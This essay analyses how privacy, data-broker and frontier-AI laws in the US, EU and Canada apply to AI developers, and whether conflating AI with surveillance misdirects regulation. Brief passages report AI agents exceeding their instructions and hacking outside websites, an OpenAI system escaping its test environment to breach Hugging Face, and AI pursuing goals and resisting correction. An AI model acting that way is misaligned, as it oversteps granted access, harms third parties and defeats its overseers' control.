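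Narrower orders could still work. They could require a developer to delete the messages, keep them out of future training runs and destroy any smaller models that relied heavily on them. If OpenAI unlawfully used shoppers' purchase data to build a system for choosing ads, for example, it could delete that system without destroying the model that answers questions. The threat of losing a whole frontier model might deter developers more, but only if they believed a regulator would carry it out.

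### Warnings, studies and subpoenas for frontier developers

The FTC has charged several companies that now build frontier models, but over their other products. The 2023 case about Amazon's Alexa comes closest to AI training. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, used recordings to improve Alexa's understanding of speech, and did not fully delete children's data when parents asked. Amazon had to delete some of the data and stop using it for training. The case relied partly on the children's privacy law, so it applies less directly to adults' chats.

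The FTC has so far issued warnings and asked questions in its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2024 it published a legally non-binding post about companies that host AI models for others. According to the privacy lawyer Libbie Canter's summary, these companies must keep any promise not to train on customers' data, wherever they made the promise, and must not hide facts that would affect a customer's decision to buy.

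In a second post, on 13 February 2024, the FTC warned that a company may break the law if it loosens its privacy policy and tells users only by editing the policy after the fact, according to Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024). The agency had already acted on this principle in 2023, when it accused a genetic testing company of changing its policy retroactively without properly telling customers or getting their consent. The company paid $75,000 and had to destroy DNA samples it had kept for more than 180 days.

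The FTC removed several older AI posts from its website in 2025, but the warning rests on Section 5 and earlier cases, so it would still hold if the post were removed. The agency's present leadership still expects companies to keep their word about privacy. When the FTC announced the OkCupid case, its head of consumer protection, Christopher Mufarrige, said that the agency "enforces the privacy promises that companies make".

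Anthropic contacted users about its 2025 change to its training terms, and OpenAI did the same for its 2026 change on marketing, so neither change was quiet. OpenAI's may be easier to challenge because it reversed an earlier statement that ruled out targeted advertising. If OpenAI shared an email address that someone had provided under the old policy, the FTC could argue that the company needed that person's agreement and that an email notice wasn't enough. The FTC has brought no such case, and OpenAI could reply that it gave fair notice and an easy way to refuse.

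The FTC's first known investigation of OpenAI began in 2023. That July, The Washington Post published a 20-page demand for documents, in which the agency asked about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. It also asked about a bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment information. The FTC has announced no charges from that investigation.

In September 2025 the FTC began a study of chatbots that act as companions. It asked Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI how they make money from users' engagement, what they do with personal information from conversations and how they protect children. The FTC can demand answers for such a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. No report seems to have appeared yet, but these studies are slow. Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, noted in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of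 Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that an earlier study of nine social media and video services took nearly four years.

The 2026 investigation is more serious. On 30 September the FTC confirmed it was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the inquiry began in the summer. It followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents went beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

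The agency sent subpoenas to both companies on 14 October. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. The inquiry therefore includes privacy, but privacy does not seem to be its main subject. Investigators could still find a broken promise about training or deletion by comparing privacy policies with internal records.

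In July 2026 the FTC also asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about the suppression of accuracy in AI systems, a proposal that has little to do with personal data. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes it as a response to alleged political bias.

### Why so few cases concern frontier developers

The FTC's record is some evidence that brokers behave worse than AI developers, but the number of cases also depends on what investigators can see. Selling a list of phones seen at a clinic is a clear harm with no close equivalent among the known practices of OpenAI or Anthropic. Brokers' practices are also easier to examine. FTC staff studied a sample of Kochava's location data that was available to almost anyone, and researchers can record what a tracking pixel sends. Outsiders cannot inspect a frontier developer's training data or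 servers in this way.

Politics also affects the numbers. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of earlier FTC investigations to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. That December the agency cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. By October 2026 it was sending subpoenas to the largest AI companies. The government's attitude changed much more in that time than the companies' privacy practices did.

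The lack of FTC charges is better evidence about some practices than others. If OpenAI were selling users' chats to brokers, it would be breaking an explicit promise, which is the easiest kind of case for the FTC to bring, and the buyers would know about the sales. Nobody has publicly produced such a buyer, which is modest evidence that the sales are not happening. The lack of a case is very weak evidence about training on scraped personal data, because developers made no promise to most of the people whose data was scraped and no court has decided whether the practice is unfair under Section 5.

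## Which laws cover which companies

The FTC can use Section 5 against almost any company that deals with the public. Laws aimed at data brokers or AI developers apply only to companies that meet their definitions, which differ so much that the same developer could be a data broker in Texas but not in California.

California, Texas, Oregon and Vermont require data brokers to register, and the first two now define the term most broadly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Broker Rules from Regulators May Catch Businesses Off Guard* (2026). One test case for comparing the definitions is a developer that trains a model on crawled web pages, including a running club's race results, and sells only access to the finished model.

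### California: no sale, no broker

California's Delete Act defines a data broker as a business that "knowingly collects and sells ..." the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship (California Civil Code section 1798.99.80). An AI developer fits some parts of this definition better than others.

| Part of the definition | Does the developer fit? |
|---|---|
| Is a business | Yes, if it operates for profit and has annual revenue above about $26.6 million |
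| Knowingly collects | Probably. It runs the crawler and knows that the pages include personal data, though not whose |
| Personal information | Unsettled, because California exempts much publicly available information |
| No direct relationship | Yes, for crawled data |
| Sells to third parties | Probably not, but unsettled when the model's answers contain personal data |

California tightened the rule on direct relationships on 1 January 2026. *Think You're Not a Data Broker?*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a person now has a direct relationship with a business only if they intend to interact with it. Even then, a business that sells data it collected about that person elsewhere can be a broker for that data. For example, a runner who subscribes to ChatGPT has a direct relationship with OpenAI when she types a question, but not when its crawler copies her race results.

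The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, wrote this rule partly with cookies and tracking pixels in mind, so it matters for OpenAI's advertising business, whose pixel reports purchases by people who may never have used ChatGPT. OpenAI has no direct relationship with those shoppers and falls outside the definition only because it doesn't sell their data.

The Delete Act uses the definition of "personal information" in the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which exempts publicly available information. The exemption covers government records, anything a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media, and information that someone else passes on, if the person had not restricted who could see it. Race results on a club's website would probably be exempt, but a stolen medical file would not be, since nobody published it lawfully. A crawler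 collects both, and it is unsettled whether a developer can have a "reasonable basis" for believing that billions of pages no one has examined were lawfully made public.

The last part of the definition, disclosing data for something of value, matters most. A subscriber who asks for a soup recipe receives no personal information, but if the subscriber asks about a named woman and the answer includes her phone number, the developer has arguably disclosed it for money.

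CalPrivacy's case against ROR Partners, a marketing firm, gives this argument some support. ROR built profiles of people and sold its clients audiences, such as frequent visitors to health clubs, as part of a wider advertising service. CalPrivacy ordered it to pay $56,600 for failing to register and rejected the idea that bundling the audiences with other services made a difference, writing that "A sale is a sale." But the comparison is imperfect because ROR's clients were paying for those audiences, and few people subscribe to a chatbot to get phone numbers.

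A 2024 amendment to the CCPA specifies that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. A developer that licenses its model weights to another company might therefore be selling personal information, if the weights contain any that isn't exempt. A developer that sells only access to its model keeps the weights, so under current rules it is probably not a data broker in California.

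### Texas: processing can be enough

Until 2025, Texas's data broker law covered only companies that earned most of their money from other people's data. *S.B. No. 2121* removed that condition. Since 1 September 2025, a data broker has been any business that "collects, processes, or transfers" personal data it did not get directly from the person concerned, even if it doesn't sell the data. The Texas Business & Commerce Code defines collecting as acquiring data by any means, which includes crawling.

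A company must also meet one of two revenue tests:

- It earns more than half its revenue in a 12-month period from processing or transferring such data, in the wording of the bill as the Texas Legislature first considered it in 2025.
- It earns revenue directly from processing or transferring the personal data of more than 50,000 Texans.

A frontier developer would easily meet the second test's threshold for the number of people. Texas has about 31 million residents, so a crawl would need to include data on only one in 620 of them. It is less clear whether the developer's revenue is linked closely enough to processing that data. According to Bloomberg Government's analysis, the law may cover a company even if the processing is incidental to its business. A developer would answer that subscribers pay for help with tasks, so its revenue does not come "directly" from processing Texans' data.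 Both readings are plausible. Privacy World's *Texas Legislature Amends Data Broker Law to Broaden Definition* (2025) advises companies to look again if they had concluded that the law did not apply to them.

Texas's original 2023 law also exempted publicly available information, which may remove most of a web crawl from the calculation. The exemption helps developers less with advertising and with non-public material, such as customer service transcripts bought from a retailer. OpenAI earns money from ads and uses shoppers' purchases to measure how well those ads work, which is closer to earning revenue from processing data than training a model is. OpenAI might reply that its pixel collects the data directly from the shopper because it runs in her own browser.

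If Texas treated a developer as a broker, the developer would have to register, post a notice and maintain a security programme. Texans would still have no state website for deleting their data from the developer's files.

### Four laws and four kinds of business

Classifying a company as a data broker determines only whether broker laws apply to it. The table below adds three other laws that a frontier developer may have to follow. SB 53 is California's law on the most capable AI models.

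| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete Act | Selling data about people without a direct relationship | Register; process deletion requests from the state platform | Companies that use such data but don't sell it |
| CCPA | Handling Californians' personal information, above certain size limits | Explain what the company collects; respect requests to delete data or refuse its sale and sharing | Publicly available information; deletion of data obtained elsewhere |
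| GDPR | Handling personal data through an EU office, or in serving or monitoring people in the EU | Have a legal basis; inform people; respect access and erasure rights | Disputes over which regulator can act |
| SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information; report serious incidents | Nothing on training data or privacy |

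The next table applies them to each business. A company that runs several businesses has to follow the rules for each.

| | Data broker | Ad tech company | Platform | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete Act | Yes | If it sells data | Not for its own users' data | Probably not |
| CCPA | Yes, except for public data | Yes | Yes | Yes for chats; much crawled data may be exempt |
| GDPR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
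| SB 53 | No | No | Only if it trains frontier models | Yes |

The Delete Act's main practical benefit is its deletion platform, DROP. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to download its deletion lists at least every 45 days, process the requests and report what they did with each one. About 250,000 Californians had already signed up by that spring. The fine for ignoring a request can reach $200 a day, according to the law firm Wiley. A broker that ignored 1,000 valid requests for 30 days could owe $6 million, over 100 times what ROR paid for not registering.

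The CCPA's deletion right covers only information a business collected from the person making the request. Brokers typically get their data from someone else. The Delete Act lets people use DROP to have that data deleted, but only by brokers. The runner can use DROP to remove her address from a broker's files, and she can ask OpenAI to delete her chats. She has no clear right under either law to make OpenAI delete the race results, even if they are not exempt as public information.

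California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing these risks, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. A leak of a million people's chats would not ordinarily count as a serious safety incident.

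The size of the training run decides who is covered, regardless of how much personal data it uses. A developer with a large enough run is covered even if it trains only on physics problems. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is six times its number of parameters times its training tokens. For Meta's model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 7.2 × 10²³, about 1/140 of the threshold in California's SB 53. A company whose only model was that size would fall outside the law, even if it had trained on every public page about every Californian. Character Technologies holds millions of users' intimate chats, but it almost certainly earned too little to face the law's strictest duties.

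The EU's AI Act also uses computing power to identify the models that need the most safety testing, but its threshold is a tenth as high. Its rule on training data summaries applies to general-purpose models below that threshold too.

### Italy's fine and the Irish office

The GDPR has no general exemption for public information, so it covers a web crawl more clearly than California's laws do. In Italy's case against OpenAI, the difficulty was deciding which country's regulator could enforce the GDPR.

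On 2 November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. It said OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", as ABC News reported in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also accused the company of failing to report a data breach, explain its practices properly, check users' ages and run an information campaign the Garante had ordered. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

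The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), a court in Rome, annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with an office in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where its main office is. The order of events decided the case, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* describes:

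1. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, when OpenAI had no EU office. Any national regulator could act.
2. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024.
3. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment.
4. The Garante issued its fine almost nine months later.

The Garante had sent Ireland its material on continuing violations, but argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before Ireland took over. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the first regulator has made a final decision. The court added that a regulator's power to act should not depend on first working out what kind of violation took place.

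*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, argues that the judgment may leave no regulator with authority over a company's early conduct. Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's office there, which did not exist when ChatGPT launched. The analysis applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that a dozen European regulators are investigating. If DeepSeek opened an EU office and had it recognised a month before one of those regulators was due to fine it, that regulator would lose the power to do so.

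ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) gives a less worrying account, in which the case "merely changes hands" and Ireland will presumably take up the allegations. The Board's opinion supports this view, since a transferred case is supposed to continue. But the opinion is guidance rather than binding law, and Ireland does not appear to have issued a decision that tests the point. Ireland has a stronger basis for acting if OpenAI still uses the disputed data, because the conduct is then ongoing. There seem to be no reports of a further appeal in Italy.

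In July 2026 the Garante fined another chatbot company, Character Technologies, €158,000 over problems that included its privacy notice and its protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. It also found that the company had been late to appoint an EU representative, which companies with no office in the EU must do. A company without an EU office has no lead regulator, which would explain why Italy could act. Italy's power over a chatbot company may therefore depend more on where the company has an office than on what it did with Italians' data.

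### Canada's four answers

Canadian regulators addressed the question that the Rome court avoided. On 6 May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the early ChatGPT. OpenAI obtained more than 99% of the data for the models' first stage of training by crawling, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

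The regulators accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected far too much personal information for it. The crawl included forums and social media, where people discuss their health, politics and children. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators also found that OpenAI needed consent and had not obtained it. OpenAI argued that people had implicitly consented, but the three regulators replied that people who posted before ChatGPT existed could not have expected this use.

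Canadian law also has an exception for "publicly available" information, but only for categories listed in regulations. The regulators wrote that OpenAI could not have relied on this exception, because a page that anyone can open is not necessarily "publicly available" in the legal sense. A page of race results could therefore be exempt in California but require consent in Canada.

The regulators treated users' chats differently. They accepted that training on chats was useful and proportionate, partly because OpenAI had removed some identifying details. But three of them held that OpenAI should have asked for express consent. Quebec's regulator found that the law required OpenAI to leave training off by default.

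OpenAI also argued that Canadian privacy law could not apply to its work before ChatGPT launched, because it had no office or employees in Canada then. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the provincial regulators rejected this argument in their full report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, reasoning that OpenAI had built the product partly from Canadians' data and still held and used those datasets.

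The four regulators then applied their own laws to the same facts and reached different outcomes, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* sets out:

| Regulator | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Federal | Complaint justified; conditionally resolved by OpenAI's changes |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on several issues; unresolved on consent |
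| British Columbia | Unresolved, because models based on scraped data break the province's consent rules |
| Alberta | Unresolved, for the same reason |

OpenAI had retired the older models and begun using a tool that masks details such as names and phone numbers in crawled and licensed data. It also promised to tell people using ChatGPT without an account that it may train on their chats, and to do so before their first message. The federal commissioner was satisfied that these changes would greatly reduce the risk to people. But the changes could not meet a legal requirement for consent to the scraping itself, because a developer has no practical way to ask everyone mentioned on the web. British Columbia and Alberta may be reading their laws correctly, but it is hard to see how any developer could train on the open web and comply.

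OpenAI's handling of deletion requests also shows why a platform like DROP would not work well for training data. The company told the regulators that it cannot make a finished model unlearn someone's details. Instead, it blocks the details from ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training if it can verify that they belong to the person asking, which is difficult when that person has a common name.

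### The bill on health data and chatbots

Members of Congress have tried to extend rules for data brokers to chatbots. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026) would ban data brokers from selling or sharing people's health and location data, and ban anyone else from supplying it to them. Its definition of health data includes health questions that people enter into an AI system.

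Someone could easily take this for a ban on chatbot companies selling health data, but the bill is narrower. It defines a broker as an entity that provides data it did not collect directly from the people concerned, in return for something of value. It would work as follows:

- A chatbot company could not sell a broker its users' messages about cancer.
- The company could sell the same messages directly to an insurer without breaking this law. It collected them from its users, so it is not a broker, and the insurer normally isn't one either. The sale might still break the company's own promises, which the FTC could punish.
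- The operator of a browser extension could not pass copied health chats to an affiliated broker, as Urban VPN's operator allegedly did.
- A broker could not sell records of clinic visits to a government agency. The bill has no exception for national security, unlike the FTC's order against Kochava.
- A developer could still train on health chats or use them to choose ads.

There are exceptions for news and for people who give a specific authorisation similar to the one US medical privacy law requires. A company's penalty could reach 15% of its parent's annual revenue, and individuals could sue.

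The bill would close a gap in the regulation of the location trade, but it would leave an AI developer free to do most of what it now does with chats. Banning every company from selling health data would protect chatbot users better. Lawmakers could also regulate how companies use data. According to Senator Markey's office, the Youth AI Privacy Act would ban ads to minors in chatbots and stop chatbots from using older data to personalise answers to minors. These rules would apply to a chatbot company even if it never sold any data.

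No Republicans sponsored either version of the health and location bill when it was introduced. Mary Gay Scanlon and four other Democrats introduced the U.S. House of Representatives version on 25 June 2026. Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate version on 13 July with two other Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

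### Privacy law, copyright law and the space between them

Some of these gaps arise where two areas of law meet. In *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, Solow-Niederman (2026) argues that AI developers benefit from a blurred boundary between privacy law and copyright law. Both govern training data, but they protect different interests. When it is unclear which rules apply, a company with good lawyers can choose whichever argument suits it.

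Solow-Niederman's main example is OpenAI. The company has argued that neither copyright nor privacy law restricted its use of training data because the data was public. Yet it has refused to disclose the same data, saying it is confidential. When the New York Times asked OpenAI to preserve users' chats for its copyright lawsuit, the company cited those users' privacy, although its crawling had raised concerns about other people's privacy.

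The article describes two ways companies take advantage of the situation. They can "buy" data from another business, which may settle the copyright question but leaves out the people the data describes, such as the man whose bankruptcy is in a newspaper's archive. They can also "ask" their own users for broad permission in the terms of service. Both methods favour established companies, because start-ups have less money to buy archives and fewer users to ask.

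The best objection is that OpenAI's positions are consistent. Each page in a collection can be public while the choice of pages is a trade secret. A company can also defend its users' private chats while copying public pages, because these are different data. On this view, privacy and copyright law remain distinct, and OpenAI is raising every available argument, as any defendant does. Solow-Niederman concedes that some overlap between areas of law is inevitable and can be desirable.

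The objection answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help the man in the archive, who still has no say in the licence and can't find out whether he is in the training data if it stays secret. The Canadian findings suggest, however, that the boundary between privacy and copyright law is not the main cause of his problem. Canada's exception for public information is narrow, so regulators there were able to apply privacy law to crawled and licensed data without settling any copyright question. California could give people a similar claim by narrowing its exemption, even if the boundary stayed blurred.

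## Whether confusing the two industries misdirects AI regulation

California regulates data brokers under one law and frontier models under another, and neither law covers much of what the other does. Some critics of AI object to this division, arguing that AI grew out of the surveillance data economy and that lawmakers should treat the two as one problem. Others fear that a lawmaker who sees an AI developer as a large data broker will write privacy rules and overlook dangers unrelated to personal data.

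### "AI is a surveillance technology"

The best-known case for treating the two industries as one comes from Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google for over a decade and now runs the private messaging service Signal. She told a Bloomberg conference in June 2023 that "AI is a surveillance technology" and that "the Venn diagram of AI concerns and privacy concerns is a circle" (HOLO, *Venn Diagram of AI Concerns and Privacy Concerns a Circle*, 2023). She gave the full argument a year later in a prize speech, which a reader reposted on NewsBlur. It makes three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that AI grew from advertising companies' data and computing power, that it depends on surveillance data, and that governments and companies use it for surveillance.

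Whittaker's account of AI's origins starts in 1996, when the Clinton administration set the terms for the commercial internet. It put no limits on companies' collection of personal data and endorsed advertising as the way to pay for online services. Search and social media companies then built huge stores of data and computing power to target ads. In 2012 researchers showed that techniques from the late 1980s could recognise images far better with more data and faster computers, and the companies that already had both took the lead.

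The 2012 result fits this history badly. Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained their system on about 1.2 million labelled photos that other academics had gathered from the web, using two graphics cards made for video games. Later events fit better. Google hired the three researchers, and in 2017 its staff designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Advertising paid for much of that work. OpenAI had no such income, and Whittaker told the AI Now Institute, a research group she co-founded, that it had to ally itself with a large company because it needed the computers. But Microsoft, the company it chose, made most of its money from software and cloud services, and Amazon, which backs Anthropic, made its money from retail and cloud services. Computing power explains these companies' position better than surveillance does. An industry's origins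 are also a poor guide to the rules it needs now. The internet began as a military project, but online shops are not regulated as military technology.

Whether AI needs surveillance data depends on how the term is defined. If it means records of behaviour, such as clicks, purchases and movements, ad-targeting systems can't work without it, but language models hardly need it. OpenAI trained the early ChatGPT models, in the first stage, almost entirely on crawled web pages, which people mostly wrote for others to read. If the term includes anything about people that a company copies without asking them, Whittaker is largely right about the leading models.

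Even in the broader sense, AI's dependence on surveillance looks like a choice. The Swiss model Apertus used no data from users. In her speech, Whittaker herself called for smaller models built with "intentionally-created data", which would make little sense if all AI needed surveillance. But her claim could become truer if developers train on more of their users' searches or buy more data from brokers.

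The third claim has the most evidence behind it. Whittaker's main example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza, according to the magazine +972. It reportedly put people on a list of targets because their data resembled that of suspected militants. The army has denied using AI to identify militants. By these accounts, Lavender matched patterns in surveillance records, as ad-targeting systems do, and was not a chatbot. Chatbots have also made surveillance cheaper, because they can compile a profile of someone for a few dollars or less. But an agency's ability to use AI for surveillance is mainly a reason to restrict the agency. A law requiring a warrant for purchased location data would apply whether the agency analyzed the data with AI or a spreadsheet.

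Whittaker now describes AI agents such as Microsoft's Copilot as a backdoor to private data (Constantin, 2026, *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*). An agent that arranges dinner with a friend may need to read the user's messages and calendar. Signal encrypts messages as they travel between phones, but this doesn't protect them from software that reads them on the phone itself. In November 2026, Signal updated its mobile apps to limit agents' access to chats, with the protection on by default (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*). Whittaker's argument about agents is better than the one about origins because it applies to any company that makes agents, including one that carries no ads and sells no data.

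### Corporate power and the example of social media

The AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power* makes a related argument about power. It criticizes a "misplaced focus" on whether a particular AI system is good or bad, and on the moral puzzles of hypothetical worlds. The institute would rather ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, linked to Microsoft's monopoly, is good for society. It sees privacy law as one tool against that power, since data helped Google, Meta and Microsoft become dominant.

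This gives lawmakers a reason to look at Google and OpenAI together even if the two handle data differently. But privacy law can also protect the strongest companies. If Congress banned purchases from data brokers, a start-up would lose a source of data, while Google would keep its users' searches. Breaking up a dominant company doesn't make its models safer either, and ten developers racing each other might well test their models less than two would. The institute has a partial answer, because it also wants firm bans on the most harmful uses of AI and opposes letting the industry evaluate itself.

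In *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (Schneier on Security, March 2024), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI shares five features that made social media harmful: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. They expected AI companies to face pressure to put ads in conversations, and thought a chatbot's operator could charge more for ads based on a user's past chats.

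Two years later ChatGPT had ads, and in some countries past chats can influence them. The prediction has held up well, although the ads appear in a separate box and Schneier and Sanders were more worried about a chatbot recommending a product because its developer had been paid. They were also right to worry about lock-in. Someone whose chatbot remembers three years of family problems will be reluctant to switch, so in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) want users to have a right to move that record elsewhere. The comparison is weaker on virality, because a social network makes money by spreading a post to millions of people, while a chatbot usually answers one person in private. Schneier and Sanders reply that AI will flood social networks with cheaply produced content. That is true, but it is still a problem with social networks.

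American senators have drawn the same comparison. *To Move Forward with AI* (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023) describes how members of both parties wanted to avoid repeating the mistakes of social media when OpenAI's Sam Altman testified in May 2023. One lesson of that history is to regulate early, which applies to almost any powerful technology. A more specific lesson is to regulate data collection and advertising, which helps only where AI does the same kind of harm as social media. Congress hasn't followed even the specific lesson. Sanders and Schneier pointed out in December 2025 that the US still had no comprehensive federal privacy law.

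### Dangers that need no personal data

In 2022 a group of scientists changed the goal of an AI system designed to find new medicines, and it generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite the case as an example of how people could misuse AI. A privacy law would not have covered the system's training data, because the data described molecules.

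Swoboda and colleagues divide the most extreme AI risks into two kinds. In one, people use AI to do great harm or cause an accident with it. In the other, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and resists correction. Neither requires the model to know anything about a particular person. If a developer removed every name, address and photo from its training data but kept the computer code, chemistry papers and security manuals, the model would probably be just as good at finding flaws in software.

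Personal data matters to some kinds of misuse. A scammer who knows the names of someone's bank and grandchild can write a more convincing message, so cutting off access to such details would reduce the harm. Strict privacy law could also slow the development of dangerous models by accident. If every province and country required consent for scraping, as British Columbia and Alberta do according to their regulators, no developer could lawfully train on the open web. But a developer could still license textbooks and code and build a model with many of the same dangerous abilities, so the rule would delay the model without anyone checking whether it was safe.

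### Four problems and two laws

A strong privacy law might require express consent for selling or using sensitive data and let people delete data about themselves regardless of where a company got it. A strong frontier safety law might require developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders check the results and hold back any model that fails.

| Problem | What the privacy law would change | What the safety law would change |
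|---|---|---|
| A broker sells a list of phones seen at a clinic | The broker would need each person's express consent | Nothing, since the broker trains no frontier model |
| A chatbot company uses health chats to choose ads | The company would need separate consent for this use | Little, unless the law also covers manipulation |
| A model reproduces a private person's address | The person could make the developer block the address and leave it out of later training | Some developers might have to test for memorised data before release |
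| A model can break into company networks | Almost nothing beforehand; afterwards, the hacked company might have to warn people whose data the attacker took | The developer would have to test for this ability and limit access to the model |

How well a privacy law protects health chats depends largely on whether it covers their use as well as their sale. A company that uses chats to choose ads on its own systems doesn't sell them, so a ban on sales would change nothing. OpenAI and Meta both say they exclude health topics from ad targeting to some extent, and a law covering use would make those promises legally binding. A lawmaker who mistakes a chatbot company for a data broker could ban the sale of chats but leave their use in ad targeting unregulated.

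Neither law fully solves the problem of the private address, because the developer can't reliably remove it from the model's weights and a chatbot with web search may find it anyway. Requiring brokers to delete the address might help more than any rule about models. The two laws could work together, because testing whether phone numbers can be extracted from a model is similar to testing whether weapon instructions can be.

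The fourth problem is already real, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have hacked outside websites. Privacy law may punish a company for poor security if an attacker reaches its customer records, but it gives no one the power to ask what a model can do before its release.

The table doesn't show which law matters more, because someone else could pick four problems that all concern privacy or four that have nothing to do with it.

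Preventing misuse of AI models sometimes conflicts with protecting users' privacy, because developers scan users' chats for misuse and keep some of them. Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, says the companies score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers. In his view, they are building the largest system of mass surveillance in history (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). He would have developers monitor the models instead of the users, by training narrow models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour and using them to check the general ones.

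Marlinspike has a competing product, a private chatbot called Confer, but Anthropic's retention rule for its most capable models shows that the conflict he describes is real. His alternative would suit cases in which the model itself misbehaves. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, raised the example of an OpenAI system that escaped its test environment and breached the AI site Hugging Face. The alternative would work less well against a human attacker who splits a harmful task into 200 innocent-looking requests, since no single answer would reveal a bad tendency in the model. A privacy law that banned all scanning would therefore make some attacks harder to catch, but a safety law that ignored privacy would give developers an excuse to keep everything. A sensible safety law would specify which chats a developer may scan, how long it may keep them and who may read them.

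### Does talk of catastrophe distract from data harms?

Critics of separate safety laws reply that lawmakers have limited time, and that hearings about AI wiping out humanity leave less of it for dealing with data brokers. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this argument: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Some add that the distraction suits AI companies because they would rather discuss future models than what they do with chats today.

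Swoboda and colleagues break this argument into four supposed effects of talking about existential risk:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates, where they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

They find little support for any of these. They think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment. On legislation, they point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. But they accept that there could be some trade-off, since removing bias from a dataset may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

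One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and much of the paper's evidence consists of well-chosen examples. But the critics also rely mainly on examples, and the California ones are hard for them to explain.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) gives more direct evidence about the public, from experiments. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed 10,800 people online in three studies between February and June 2024, most in the US and the rest in the UK. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

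The alarming headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. The second study found a possible distraction effect, with readers of the headlines rating the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest study found no such effect. In the third study, all groups considered present harms more likely than existential ones and rated the impact of both about equally.

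*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the experiment as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment used only five headlines and measured the opinions of paid survey participants. A person can worry about two issues at once more easily than a committee can hold hearings on both. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It also cites researchers who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

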